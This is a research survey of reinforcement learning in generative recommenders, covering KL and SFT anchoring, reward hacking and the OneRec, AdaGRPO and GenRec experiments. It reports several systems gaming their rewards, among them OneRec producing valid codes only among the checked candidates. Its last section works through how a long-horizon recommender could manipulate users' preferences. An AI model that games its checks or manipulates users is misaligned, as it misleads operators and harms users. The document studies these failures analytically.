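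For reinforcement learning, the system picks 1 percent of users, generates 512 videos for each and scores them all. As in GRPO, each video's advantage is its score relative to its group. The variant, Early-Clipped GRPO (ECPO), changes the updates for videos that score below average. Ordinary GRPO multiplies each video's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. If a poor video has become ten times as likely since then, the update against it is ten times as strong, which can destabilize training. ECPO caps this ratio at 1 + ε + δ, where ε is the usual clipping range and δ is 0.1. With an ε of 0.2, the update could be at most 1.3 times its normal strength.

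Like PPO's clipping, the cap limits each update but not the total drift.

### Imitation in place of a KL penalty

Kuaishou's engineers dropped the KL penalty in OneRec. They run SFT alongside reinforcement learning and rely on the SFT loss to keep the model stable. SFT uses a live stream of sessions that users saw, excluding the half with the shortest play time.

An SFT loss restrains a policy differently from a KL penalty. Let π_d be the distribution of videos in the SFT data and γ the weight on the SFT loss. Training then maximizes

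J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) + γ Σ π_d(a) log π(a).

Apart from a constant, the second term is −γ KL(π_d ‖ π), with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the best policy makes the derivative equal to the same constant μ for every item with some probability in the data:

r(a) + γ π_d(a)/π(a) = μ, so π(a) = γ π_d(a) / (μ − r(a)).

The SFT loss penalizes taking probability away from logged videos, but it doesn't depend on where that probability goes. Halving the probability of every logged video raises the loss by γ log 2, or about 0.69γ, whether the other half goes to a slightly unusual video or to one that has never appeared in the log. The usual KL penalty would be infinite in the second case.

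The three-item catalog illustrates the difference. Its bait item makes up 0.1 percent of the data and has a predicted reward of 3 but a true value of −1.

| SFT weight γ | Useful | Routine | Bait | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.524 | 0.474 | 0.002 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.540 | 0.456 | 0.004 | 0.764 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.396 | 0.108 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.551 | −0.201 |

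At a weight of 1, the bait makes up 55 percent of recommendations, compared with 0.9 percent under a KL penalty of the same strength. Its share would be about the same if it had never appeared in the data. The best achievable true value is also lower, at about 0.764 compared with just under 0.8. A large enough γ does hold the policy in place, but the protection weakens quite suddenly as γ falls from 3 to 2.

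Kuaishou's choice may still have been safe. SFT covers far more users than the 1 percent sampled for reinforcement learning, which probably makes its effective weight large, although the report does not give the balance between the two losses. The policy also learns only from videos it generates, so a video it almost never proposes has little chance to collect a reward. Both protections are looser than an explicit penalty and depend on details of the training setup.

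### When higher predictions stopped paying off

To study reinforcement learning in isolation, the engineers replaced the P-Score with one simple reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video (view-through). They then compared real watch time and app stay time, the total time spent in the app.

Generating the training samples with the current policy instead of the fixed pre-trained model raised predicted view-through by 5.61 percent. But the gain in app stay time over Kuaishou's traditional system rose only from 1.51 to 1.56 percent. The engineers blamed an imperfect reward that had led to "slight reward hacking".

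They call the two sample generators "reference models", but neither was the reference in a KL penalty, because OneRec had no such penalty. Switching generators therefore did not change what the policy was penalized for moving away from. It did loosen a different restraint, because a policy that learns only from the pre-trained model's samples gets no reward-model scores for videos outside them.

The 0.05-point difference in stay time is too small to support a firm conclusion. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1 percent as statistically significant. *PROMISE* (2026) reports a later Kuaishou test with about 20 million users in each group, in which the 95 percent confidence interval for app usage time ran from +0.04 to +0.20 percent. The new samples may have raised stay time by somewhat more than 0.05 points, or not at all.

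Other changes to the training procedure make a better case for the engineers' suspicion. All used the same view-through reward.

| Change to the training samples | Predicted view-through | Watch time | App stay time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search instead of random sampling | +1.5% | +0.90 points | +0.60 points |
| 512 samples per user instead of 128 | +2.0% | +0.51 points | +0.33 points |
| 2,048 samples per user instead of 512 | +0.1% | +0.11 points | −0.04 points |
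| Current policy instead of pre-trained model | +5.6% | +0.84 points | +0.05 points |

Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sequences at each step, raised stay time twelve times as much as sampling from the current policy did, although it raised predicted view-through only about a quarter as much. Watch time still rose by 0.84 points with the current policy's samples, so this was not overoptimization in the strict sense, where the true reward falls. The policy may have recommended videos that people watched for longer, at the expense of time they would have spent elsewhere in the app.

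A closer match comes from a test in which the engineers varied how many candidates the system generated for each request, with and without reinforcement learning. Every figure except predicted view-through is a change from the traditional system.

| Candidates | Gain in predicted view-through from RL | Watch time, without → with RL | Stay time, without → with RL | Videos viewed, without → with RL |
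|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +8.08% | +1.62% → +3.17% | −0.10% → +0.39% | −4.18% → −9.87% |
| 128 | +6.61% | +4.61% → +5.22% | +1.11% → +1.49% | −12.75% → −15.06% |
| 512 | +2.05% | +6.32% → +5.88% | +1.66% → +1.75% | −15.54% → −13.88% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped with 32 candidates. With 512, the number Kuaishou uses in production, predicted view-through rose by 2.05 percent, but real watch time fell by 0.41 percent and stay time hardly changed relative to the version without reinforcement learning.

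Watch time could have fallen even if every view-through prediction were correct, because a policy that favors short videos can increase views while reducing watch time. At 512 candidates, people viewed about 2 percent more videos with reinforcement learning than without it, so their watch time per video fell by roughly 2.3 percent. If that is what happened, the reward measured the wrong thing for a company that cares about watch time, which is a small example of the target gap.

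The damage to longer lists in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* could be another reason the gain in stay time shrank from 0.49 to 0.09 points, since a system that chooses from 512 candidates depends on the part of the list that got worse. It doesn't explain why predicted view-through and watch time moved in opposite directions.

Without reinforcement learning, going from 32 to 512 candidates raised stay time from −0.10 to +1.66 percent, while the number of videos viewed fell by another 11 points. Selecting from more candidates therefore shifted viewing toward fewer, longer views. Adding reinforcement learning strengthened that shift at 32 and 128 candidates but partly reversed it at 512.

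Switching from view-through to the P-Score removed this trade-off. Adding a P-Score reward to OneRec raised stay time by 0.26 percent on the main app and 0.22 percent on Kuaishou Lite. It also raised watch time and the number of videos viewed.

### Invalid outputs and content farms

Two side effects needed separate fixes. The first was that OneRec generated many code combinations that matched no video. It chooses from 8,192 possible codes at each of three positions, which allows about 550 billion combinations. Kuaishou has only billions of videos, so most combinations are invalid. The pre-trained model had largely learned to avoid these, but after reinforcement learning they made up more than half of the generated candidates.

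The engineers attribute the problem to negative advantages. When training lowers the probability of a below-average video, most of the freed probability goes to whichever output was already most likely. Other valid codes become about as unlikely as invalid ones, so a search for 128 candidates starts to return both. The invalid outputs may have had little total probability, in which case a measure of overall divergence would have barely reflected them, but they were still a serious fault in a recommender that needs a long list of candidates.

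The engineers fixed this by adding a second reward for valid output. The system took 5 of the 128 candidates for each user, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignored the invalid ones. When the engineers checked the five most probable candidates, those soon became 100 percent valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to produce valid codes only among the candidates that were checked. Checking five random candidates instead raised overall validity to 95 percent with no later decline, and stay time improved by 0.13 percent.

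The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a newer Kuaishou model, which writes out its reasoning before it recommends. Its reward is 1 for naming an item the user chose and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a factor for the variety of the recommendations. Most samples miss, and training was more likely to collapse into invalid codes when those misses were not given a lower weight. Reinforcement learning can evidently cause this collapse in a generative recommender even when the reward contains no learned engagement model to exploit.

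The second side effect was a rise in videos from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-edit other people's clips. Without a filter after generation, OneRec showed far more of these videos than the traditional system had. The engineers set a target share for them and, whenever the share exceeded the target, multiplied the videos' P-Scores by a factor below 1. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and stay time remained stable.

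This is a problem for anyone who relies on engagement tests, because removing some of the farm videos did not reduce engagement, and their earlier spread had not stopped OneRec from beating the old system on the company's main measures. Kuaishou noticed the farm videos because it also tracked the kind of content shown, and it corrected for them by adding a new preference to the reward. It did this to protect the platform's ecosystem of creators, and did not measure whether viewers were better off. The comparison was between two whole systems, so the rise in farm videos may have come from imitation or from the loss of the old pipeline's filters as much as from reinforcement learning.

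### How much did reinforcement learning add?

OneRec's best-known results, stay-time gains of 0.54 percent on Kuaishou and 1.24 percent on Kuaishou Lite, came from the complete system. Most of the gain over the old system came from sources other than the training reward.

Part of OneRec's advantage came from fresher recommendations. To save computing power at busy times, Kuaishou's old system showed some users cached results from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced part of this cached traffic. The engineers therefore set up another group in which the old system always computed new results. Compared with that group, OneRec's advantage shrank to 0.20 percent on Kuaishou and 0.55 percent on Kuaishou Lite, and likes on Lite were 1.71 percent lower with OneRec.

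The method of choosing among OneRec's candidates also mattered. After reinforcement learning, showing OneRec's own top results raised stay time on Kuaishou by only 0.01 percent over the old system, while likes fell by 2.00 percent and follows by 2.88 percent. When a reward model chose among the candidates instead, stay time rose by 0.54 percent over the old system, likes by 2.43 percent and follows by 3.24 percent. Selection by the reward model therefore added about twice as much stay time as P-Score training, which had added 0.26 percent in its own test.

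Anchoring the generator with a KL penalty or an SFT loss does not constrain the selection step, so a company could hold the generator close to past behavior and still show people whatever a faulty reward model ranks highest. If a system draws 512 independent samples and shows the one with the highest score, the formula for best-of-n sampling implies that the result can be up to 5.2 nats from the generator's own distribution. This figure is only a rough guide for OneRec, because its candidates come from a beam search and are not independent. *PROMISE* gives a learned reward even more influence at this stage by using it to guide the search itself, which raised app usage time per user by 0.12 percent on Kuaishou.

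### Real feedback against the reward model

OneRec-V2, from August 2025, was trained differently. OneRec was by then serving a quarter of the traffic, so Kuaishou had plenty of user reactions to the model's own recommendations and could use those instead of predictions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* bases its reward on play time, measured as a percentile rank within the user's own history. The top quarter of each training batch gets an advantage of +1, videos with explicit negative feedback such as a "dislike" get −1, and the rest get 0.

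A new algorithm, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), makes the negative updates safer. When training lowers the probability π of an output, the usual gradient contains the factor 1/π. This factor is 1,000 for an output with a probability of 0.001, so the least likely outputs receive the largest updates. GBPO limits the factor to 1/(1 − π), which is about 1 in this example.

GBPO's positive updates are close to ordinary imitation. Nobody can compute how likely the old pipeline was to show a given video, so for videos from that pipeline, GBPO uses the current model's probability instead. The gradient for a video with an advantage of +1 is then the gradient of log π, as in SFT. This part of V2's training amounts to SFT on the best quarter of viewings, with weights of 1 or 0 instead of the Netflix study's exponential weights. Like the Netflix method, it raises the probability only of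 videos that somebody has watched.

Kuaishou's engineers say that rewards from user feedback can avoid reward hacking. The claim is reasonable for hacking that exploits errors in a reward model, but it does not cover viewing that people regret, unless they also press the dislike button.

The report compares the two kinds of reward directly, in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. All figures are changes from the first OneRec.

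| Measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: app stay time | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Lite: app stay time | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: likes | +7.80% | +4.01% | +6.27% |
| Lite: comments | +11.28% | +3.96% | +7.00% |

Real feedback raised stay time by 0.03 and 0.05 points more, again below what Kuaishou counts as significant. The report also gives some idea of the noise, because it describes an earlier experiment as using the same real-feedback setup. In that experiment, stay time rose 0.227 percent on Kuaishou and 0.353 percent on Lite, and comments on Kuaishou rose 6.39 percent. The corresponding figures in the table are 0.299, 0.213 and 0.94 percent. Stay time therefore differed more between the two runs of the real-feedback method than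 between the two methods.

The reward model's advantage in comments and likes is much larger, at least in the main app, but the comparison changed both the source of the reward and the kinds of feedback in it. The P-Score combines many kinds of predicted feedback, while the real-feedback reward is mostly about play time. Each system improved most on what its reward contained. To find out whether predictions cause reward hacking, Kuaishou would have to train on predicted and real versions of the same feedback.

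The results count against severe hacking of the deployed reward model. A policy that badly exploited the model's faults should have lost real likes and comments, but this one gained them. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because V2 also had a new architecture and the report includes no V2 group without reinforcement learning. The same applies to V2's main result, a gain in stay time over the first OneRec of 0.467 percent on Kuaishou and 0.741 percent on Lite. In that comparison, V2 also used a larger model and much longer user histories.

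A cleaner test compared real-feedback training with and without videos that OneRec itself had recommended, keeping the total amount of data about the same. Training only on videos from the old pipeline raised stay time on Kuaishou by 0.165 percent but reduced comments by 4.98 percent. Training that included OneRec's own recommendations raised stay time by 0.227 percent and comments by 6.39 percent. The size of the improvement in comments is uncertain because comments varied so much between runs, but nearly every other interaction measure improved too.

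Kuaishou used only real feedback in the V2 launch test to keep the system simple, but it still uses learned rewards. *OneMall* takes its rewards from a ranking model. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an advertising system that updates continually through supervised and reinforcement learning. A reward system scores some users' cases even when those users have given no explicit response. An October follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), says that the production system still includes reward estimation. Valuable responses to ads are presumably rare, so real feedback alone would give the system little to learn from.

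### What happened at full traffic

Most OneRec tests changed only part of what people saw. For V2, the engineers also sent every request from a group of 1 percent of users to the new model. Stay time rose by 0.405 percent on Kuaishou and 0.958 percent on Lite, and likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 12.8 to 31.0 percent.

Views of cold-start videos (new uploads with little or no viewing history) fell by 44.7 percent on Kuaishou and 36.7 percent on Lite. Cluster density rose by 11.7 and 7.9 percent, respectively. The report does not define this measure but treats the rise as a concern, and the name suggests that recommendations were bunching into groups of similar videos.

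The test cannot show how much of the drop reinforcement learning caused, because it had no group that used V2 without reinforcement learning. Training by imitation also puts new videos at a disadvantage, because few people have watched them. Traditional pipelines contain special rules that give new uploads an audience, and sending every request to one model may have bypassed those rules. The published comparison is with the first OneRec, but it is unclear whether the comparison group sent all its requests to that model or kept the usual mix of old and new systems. If it kept the mix, removing the old pipeline could account for much of the drop.

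The effect was easy to miss at a smaller scale. When the first OneRec handled about a quarter of requests, Kuaishou reported that cold-start performance had improved along with everything else. A short engagement test would also have missed the effect at full traffic, since people were spending more time in the app. Any harm to users would come later, if uploaders gave up or the recommender never identified which new videos were good.

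*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), a later remedy that Kuaishou tested in its Brazilian app, gives new videos a separate part of the model and reserves a quota of candidates for them, rather than relying on the reward or an anchor. Together with separate parts for watch time and sharing, this raised the cold-start measure by 2.09 percent and usage time by 0.37 percent. The comparison was with a single-decoder OneRec followed by the same ranking stages, so these gains do not show how much of the loss at full traffic such quotas would recover.

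Kuaishou has also kept other stages around its generative models. *PIT* (2026) names OneRec-V2 as the production baseline in two of the company's main settings in February 2026. But in August, *SWIM* (2026) described a main-feed pipeline that still had separate retrieval, ranking and re-ranking stages, and used a learned evaluator to choose among about 70 possible lists.

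## How else have recommender builders kept training near observed behavior?

Recommender builders faced drift before generative models arrived. They wanted to improve a policy using logs from an older one, but those logs contained little information about items the older policy rarely showed. Two earlier methods handled this without a reward model. Most newer methods, like OneRec's SFT term, restrain a policy that learns from predicted or automatically computed rewards.

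### Learning from another policy's log

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a YouTube recommender by reweighting logged feedback. With π_b as the behavior policy and π as the new one,

Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ π_b(a) [ π(a)/π_b(a) ] r(a),

so multiplying each logged reward by the ratio in brackets gives an estimate of what the new policy would earn. The ratio corrects the estimate but does not hold the new policy near the old one. If the new policy picks a video 1 percent of the time and the old one picked it 0.01 percent of the time, the ratio is 100, and a single lucky view can dominate an update. The researchers therefore capped the ratio. Once a video reaches the cap, its update is a fixed multiple of the one that reward-weighted SFT would make, so training goes back to imitating logged successes.

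Liang and Vlassis (2022) removed the ratio altogether in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*. Since x is never less than 1 + log x, any policy's expected reward satisfies

Σ π(a) r(a) ≥ Σ π_b(a) r(a) [ 1 + log( π(a)/π_b(a) ) ],

provided that rewards are not negative. Only Σ π_b(a) r(a) log π(a) depends on the new policy, and maximizing it amounts to SFT with each logged choice weighted by its reward. The bound is exact when the two policies agree. Elsewhere it falls short of the true value by at most R × KL(π_b ‖ π), where R is the highest possible reward. The method is "local" because its estimate is only reliable near the old policy. Liang and Vlassis argue that this suits recommenders, since the deployed policy is usually decent and companies update it often.

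The best policy under this bound chooses each item with probability proportional to π_b(a) r(a). If users engaged with the three-item catalog as predicted, the bait's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and true value would reach 0.826, slightly more than any KL penalty achieved. Linear weights do well in this example because a reward of 3 can only triple an item's weight.

### When can a policy trust its ranker?

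Unlike these two methods, GRPO with a learned reward scores items outside the log, and the ranker that supplies the scores may be wrong about them. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, the JD.com study from June 2026, therefore introduces AdaGRPO, which decides for each training example whether to use the reward. The reward is the click prediction of a production ranker trained on logged clicks and purchases.

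The researchers first compared where the recommender and the ranker each placed the user's chosen item among 50 or 128 candidates. They counted a case as hard if the recommender placed that item outside its top third.

| Cases | Candidates | Average place by recommender | Average place by ranker | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.48 |
| All | 128 | 35.6 | 35.9 | −0.28 |
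| Hard | 50 | 30.1 | 18.7 | +11.4 |
| Hard | 128 | 77.1 | 46.3 | +30.8 |

Hard cases made up 42 percent of the total with 50 candidates and 34 percent with 128. By subtraction, the ranker must have moved the chosen item in the easy cases down by about 7.5 places with 50 candidates and about 16 with 128.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers selected the hard cases. They chose cases where the recommender did badly, so almost any other ordering would do better. A random shuffle of 50 candidates would put the chosen item at about place 25 on average, a gain of 5 places, and a shuffle of 128 would gain about 13. The ranker clearly beat a shuffle, but any two rankings with similar overall accuracy and different mistakes would show the same pattern. Each would appear to improve on the other when tested on the other's failures.

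AdaGRPO applies two tests to each training example:

- **Difficulty.** The recommender computes the probability of the item the user chose and ranks it among 50 sampled candidates. The example passes if the item falls outside the top third.
- **Reliability.** The ranker scores the chosen item, the candidates and five items generated for other users. The example passes if the chosen item is in the top third and all five unrelated items fall below the 90 percent mark.

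The loss for example i is

Lᵢ = L_SFT + λ αᵢ L_GRPO,

where αᵢ is 1 if the example passes both tests and 0 otherwise. Every example therefore contributes to SFT, and an example that fails either test contributes nothing else. There is no KL penalty. When the researchers applied similar tests to their earlier comparison, 12 to 13 percent of cases passed both, and the ranker's average gain rose to 23 places among 50 candidates and 60 among 128. These gains say little about the ranker, because the tests admit only cases where the recommender puts the chosen item outside the top third and the ranker puts it inside. Moving an item from place 30 to a random place in the top third would already gain about 22 places.

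The reliability test is also fairly lenient in that it measures whether the ranker can tell a user's plausible purchases from items generated for strangers. GRPO needs the ranker to choose among the plausible purchases, which is much harder.

### What the gate achieved

The researchers trained on about 175,000 interaction sequences from one week and tested on the following two weeks. At the end of training, the results were:

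| Training | Hit rate in top 10 | Hit rate in top 50 | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and SFT, fixed mixture | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the average predicted click score in the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216 while accuracy fell. This looks like overoptimization, but unstable training probably caused some of the loss in accuracy. If GRPO's only problem had been optimizing the reward too far, it should have had the highest predicted score, but the fixed mixture reached 0.239 and kept its accuracy. The rise in invalid outputs also suggests unstable training.

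The fixed mixture used a weight tuned on validation data, so it was a reasonable baseline. But AdaGRPO also applies the reward to fewer examples, and the paper includes no run with a random gate that admits the same share of examples, so it is hard to tell whether choosing the right examples mattered or whether less reward training was enough.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The paper divides the test set into five equal groups by difficulty and gives hit rates for the fixed mixture and AdaGRPO in each. Across the groups, the fixed mixture averages 10.66 percent and AdaGRPO 10.71 percent, a difference of 0.05 points, but the overall results for the same two models differ by 0.57 points. Because the groups are equal in size, the two sets of figures cannot both be right.

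AdaGRPO's top-ten hit rate still declined late in training, from a peak of 12.18 percent to 11.63 percent at the end of the run, losing nearly half its gain over SFT. Some of that decline may be noise, since the highest score among many checkpoints is usually partly luck. The researchers also kept the training set small, partly because standard GRPO on more data led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in accuracy. They say a robust remedy is still under development, so nobody yet knows whether the gate would keep working over much longer training.

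JD.com tested the fixed mixture and AdaGRPO live in different weeks of March, each against the production system of the time.

| Change from production system | Fixed mixture | AdaGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Effective item page views | +0.09% | +0.43% |
| Click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27% |
| Time spent | +0.01% | +0.23% |
| Product categories clicked | +0.16% | +0.28% |

All four AdaGRPO gains were statistically significant, but for the fixed mixture only the change in categories was. The researchers warn against comparing the two results directly, since the weeks and control groups differed. Offline, the fixed mixture had raised predicted clicks by about a fifth over SFT, but it brought no measurable gain in real clicks in the live test.

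### Correcting the reward as well as anchoring the policy

In April 2026, many of the same researchers had described *GenRec*, a JD.com recommender unrelated to the Netflix system of the same name. Its reward model gives every generated product a preference score between 0 and 1. The team found that the policy could generate valid products that scored reasonably well but were irrelevant to the user, so they added a relevance gate that sets the reward to zero when a product's relevance falls below a small threshold. They also gave any generated product that the user had clicked or ordered the highest reward in its group, so that the reward model could not undervalue it.

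GenRec uses an SFT loss on clicked and ordered products instead of a KL penalty. It tests the gate and the SFT loss separately and together.

| Training | Hit rate in top 50 | Predicted score of top item | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.9% | 0.1027 | 4.96% |
| GRPO, no gate or SFT loss | 69.8% | 0.1045 | 1.75% |
| GRPO with SFT loss | 70.2% | 0.1067 | 1.96% |
| GRPO with gate | 72.5% | 0.1177 | 6.03% |
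| GRPO with both | 74.4% | 0.1212 | 2.68% |

Without the gate, predicted scores rose slightly while accuracy fell by 2.2 points. The SFT loss recovered only 0.4 points, whereas the gate recovered more than the full 2.2. Correcting the reward therefore helped more in this experiment than anchoring the policy to behavior, although a heavier SFT loss might have narrowed the difference. Ungated training also reached lower predicted scores than gated training, so the researchers' diagnosis of reward hacking doesn't fully explain these results either.

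In a month-long live test, the SFT model raised clicks by 8.5 percent and transactions by 7.3 percent over the existing system. With reinforcement learning, the gains were 9.5 and 8.7 percent. As at Kuaishou, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also had more success changing the reward than strengthening the anchor. To stop their reward from favoring items that score well for everyone, they subtracted each item's average score before training. For beauty products, this raised the number of different items ranked first from 837 to 1,830, while raising the KL coefficient tenfold had barely changed it. However, the hit rate in the top ten fell from 0.0843 to 0.0813. For sports products, the same correction raised both the number of items and the hit rate.

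### Rewarding a match with the log

A builder can also avoid using predicted engagement as the reward. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ReRe, a method that gives the model a point for naming the user's next choice and penalizes confident wrong answers. Kong and colleagues adopted this reward for MiniOneRec. Both methods were published in October 2025 and keep an explicit KL term.

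A policy has much less room to exploit a match reward than a learned reward model, which may overrate items nobody has seen. A match reward never gives such items a positive score. Apart from the penalty, an item's expected reward is its chance of being chosen next, so the policy can raise its reward only by predicting choices better. The policy can still memorize its training examples, but testing it on new users' choices would reveal that.

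The reward also keeps the policy close to the logged behavior, even if the KL term has almost no effect. ReRe uses a KL coefficient of 0.001. Under the exponential formula, if one item has a 3 percent chance of being chosen next and another has a 2 percent chance, training multiplies the first item's odds against the second by e^(0.01/0.001), or about 22,000. This is a rough estimate because GRPO rescales the rewards, but the penalty is clearly weak. Tan and colleagues weaken it further by updating the reference policy during training, because they found that a policy learning a new domain may need to move far from its starting point.

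Some of the experiments started from a general language model that had never been trained on the log. The KL term then pulled the policy toward a model without data on these users' behavior, and the match reward tied the policy to the log. On two Amazon datasets, this version did better than one that began with SFT, but SFT helped on Yelp, where the language model had less information about local businesses.

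A match reward reflects whatever shaped the log. Suppose users choose two videos equally often when they see them, but the old recommender showed one ten times as often. The log then contains ten times as many choices of that video, so the reward favors it. Using a match reward avoids a reward model's estimation error, but it doesn't remove the target gap or the old system's influence over what people could choose.

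Tan and colleagues compared the match reward with the scores of SASRec, a conventional recommender. These are the resulting NDCG@10 scores:

| Dataset | Policy trained on match and ranking reward | Policy trained on SASRec scores | SASRec itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.1256 | 0.0414 | 0.0806 |
| Toys | 0.0762 | 0.0197 | 0.0374 |

The policy trained on SASRec's scores was about half as accurate as SASRec. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is some of the clearest evidence of overoptimization in a recommender. Kong and colleagues saw the same thing when they kept the reward for a match but replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores.

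The match reward's weakness is that most attempts earn nothing. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026) reports 1,000 steps of GRPO from an SFT model, using two rewards of this kind. About 95 percent of the sampled groups gave no learning signal. Both runs finished with hit rates 2.4 percent below the SFT model's, and the two runs' main scores were identical to four decimal places.

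### Anchoring the items that training does not sample

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* proposes out-of-rollout anchoring to address the damage that GRPO with a match reward did further down the list, where the ordinary KL term does not reach. For each user, the method picks 16 items that training did not sample but that share at least their first code with a sampled item. It then rescales the SFT model's probabilities and the current policy's so that each set sums to one over those 16 items, and penalizes the KL divergence between them.

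On office products, the new term raised the share of users whose next item was in the top 500 from GRPO's 47.7 percent to 52.1 percent, close to the SFT model's 52.8 percent. It also kept the improvement in the top ten. On four other datasets, the top-500 figure returned to the SFT level or slightly above. The relative scores of unsampled items moved by only 0.19 nats, compared with 1.53 without the term.

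The rescaling lets training shift probability from all 16 items to the sampled ones without penalty, as long as the 16 keep their relative scores. This helps when the aim is to improve the top of the list without disturbing the rest. It would not stop a policy from giving most of its probability to an item that a learned reward model overrates, and the experiments did not use a learned reward model.

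*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* reports that recall collapsed in Pinterest's PinGER and Kuaishou's Multi-Decoder OneRec unless training included an extra term that kept the model close to its pretrained version.

### Has anyone measured the whole curve?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty for a language model and recorded both proxy and gold reward. A brief search found no recommender study that varied the KL coefficient and reported both predicted reward and a separate measure of quality.

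Tan and colleagues tested KL penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Smaller values generally worked better, although they warn that too small a value can make learning too aggressive. Because they used the match reward, their test shows how much the penalty slows useful learning, not how well it protects against a faulty reward model. *DARLR* (2025), a method for training recommenders on logged data, earned the most reward with moderate penalties on uncertainty and entropy. Neither is a KL penalty, and the reported results don't include a separate curve for the proxy reward.

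Li and colleagues used a learned reward, but they tried only two penalty coefficients and reported accuracy and variety, not the reward. Their training may also have been too short for the penalty to matter. In a related run with a low learning rate, the policy ended only 0.47 nats from the SFT model. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for that distance is about 0.005, which is small relative to rewards that GRPO rescales to a standard deviation of 1. A useful sweep would need much larger coefficients or much longer runs.

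Kuaishou may be able to run the experiment more cheaply. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* describes a system that applies the KL-penalized objective while serving recommendations, with the generator left unchanged. At each step, it ranks the possible codes by

log P(j) + R(j)/β,

where P is the generator's probability for code j and R its predicted value. Because changing β requires no retraining, the company could give different groups of users different values and plot predicted engagement against real engagement. Such a curve would still leave out the target gap.

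The methods differ in what they hold in place and in how their builders judged them:

| Method | What is anchored | To what | By which term | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction, YouTube | Estimate of the new policy's reward | Logged feedback | Capped probability ratio | Live viewing |
| Local policy improvement | Policy | Behavior policy | Reward-weighted SFT loss | Held-out choices |
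| Exponential weighting, Netflix | Policy | Logged choices | Weights of exp(r/λ) | Held-out, highly rated choices |
| OneRec, Kuaishou | Policy | Recent logged sessions | SFT loss | Predicted and live engagement |
| AdaGRPO, JD.com | Policy and use of the reward | Users' next choices | SFT loss and two tests | Held-out choices, predicted clicks, live engagement |
| GenRec, JD.com | Policy and reward | Clicked and ordered products | SFT loss, relevance gate | Held-out choices, predicted scores, live clicks and sales |
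| MiniOneRec and ReRe | Policy | Reference policy and users' next choices | KL penalty and match reward | Held-out choices |
| Out-of-rollout anchoring | Relative scores of unsampled items | SFT model | KL penalty on 16 items | Held-out choices, top 10 to top 500 |
| Reward-guided decoding, Kuaishou | Ranking of codes during serving | Unchanged generator | KL-penalized score | Offline and live business results |

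## Can a recommender stay close to past behavior and still manipulate users?

Each anchor described so far compares a recommender's output with earlier recommendations or logged choices, but none measures how the recommendations affect users. A recommender could therefore stay close to its reference policy and still change what people want in ways they would object to. Simulations and simple arithmetic show how this could happen. The evidence that deployed systems do this is much weaker, partly because platforms observe clicks rather than preferences.

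### Influence and manipulation

Every recommender influences its users. Someone who likes nature films may see a documentary about birds and take up birdwatching, and few people would call that manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for a more worrying kind of influence. It compares the recommender's policy with one trained by the same process in a world where recommendations cannot change what a user later wants. If the two policies ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence, which they call user tampering. Showing the bird documentary is tampering if the recommender chose it because birdwatchers watch more television, but not if it would have shown it to any fan of nature films.

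The test also flags changes that people welcome. A language-learning app would fail the test if it started beginners on easy stories because early success makes them want to read more. A workable definition of manipulation must also require that the user would reject the change if they understood how it came about.

Neither condition requires anyone to intend the result. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) examines the separate case in which a designer deliberately rewards a recommender for shifting political opinions. An anchor offers little protection in that case because the same designer sets its strength.

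### Why a long horizon rewards changing the user

A recommender can increase its total reward by tampering with users' preferences if the new preferences lead to more reward later. Training only for the next click doesn't reward this, but training for total engagement over many steps does. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences produce more long-term reward than others: the catalog may hold more content that satisfies them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

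Suppose someone clicks on 40 percent of posts from their own political side and 10 percent from the other side. Suppose also that each opposing post annoys them enough to multiply their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. Over 30 posts, showing only their own side gets an average of 12 clicks. Showing seven opposing posts first loses about two clicks but raises the click rate to 75 percent for the other 23 posts, for a total of about 18. A recommender trained only on the next click would never favor an opposing post.

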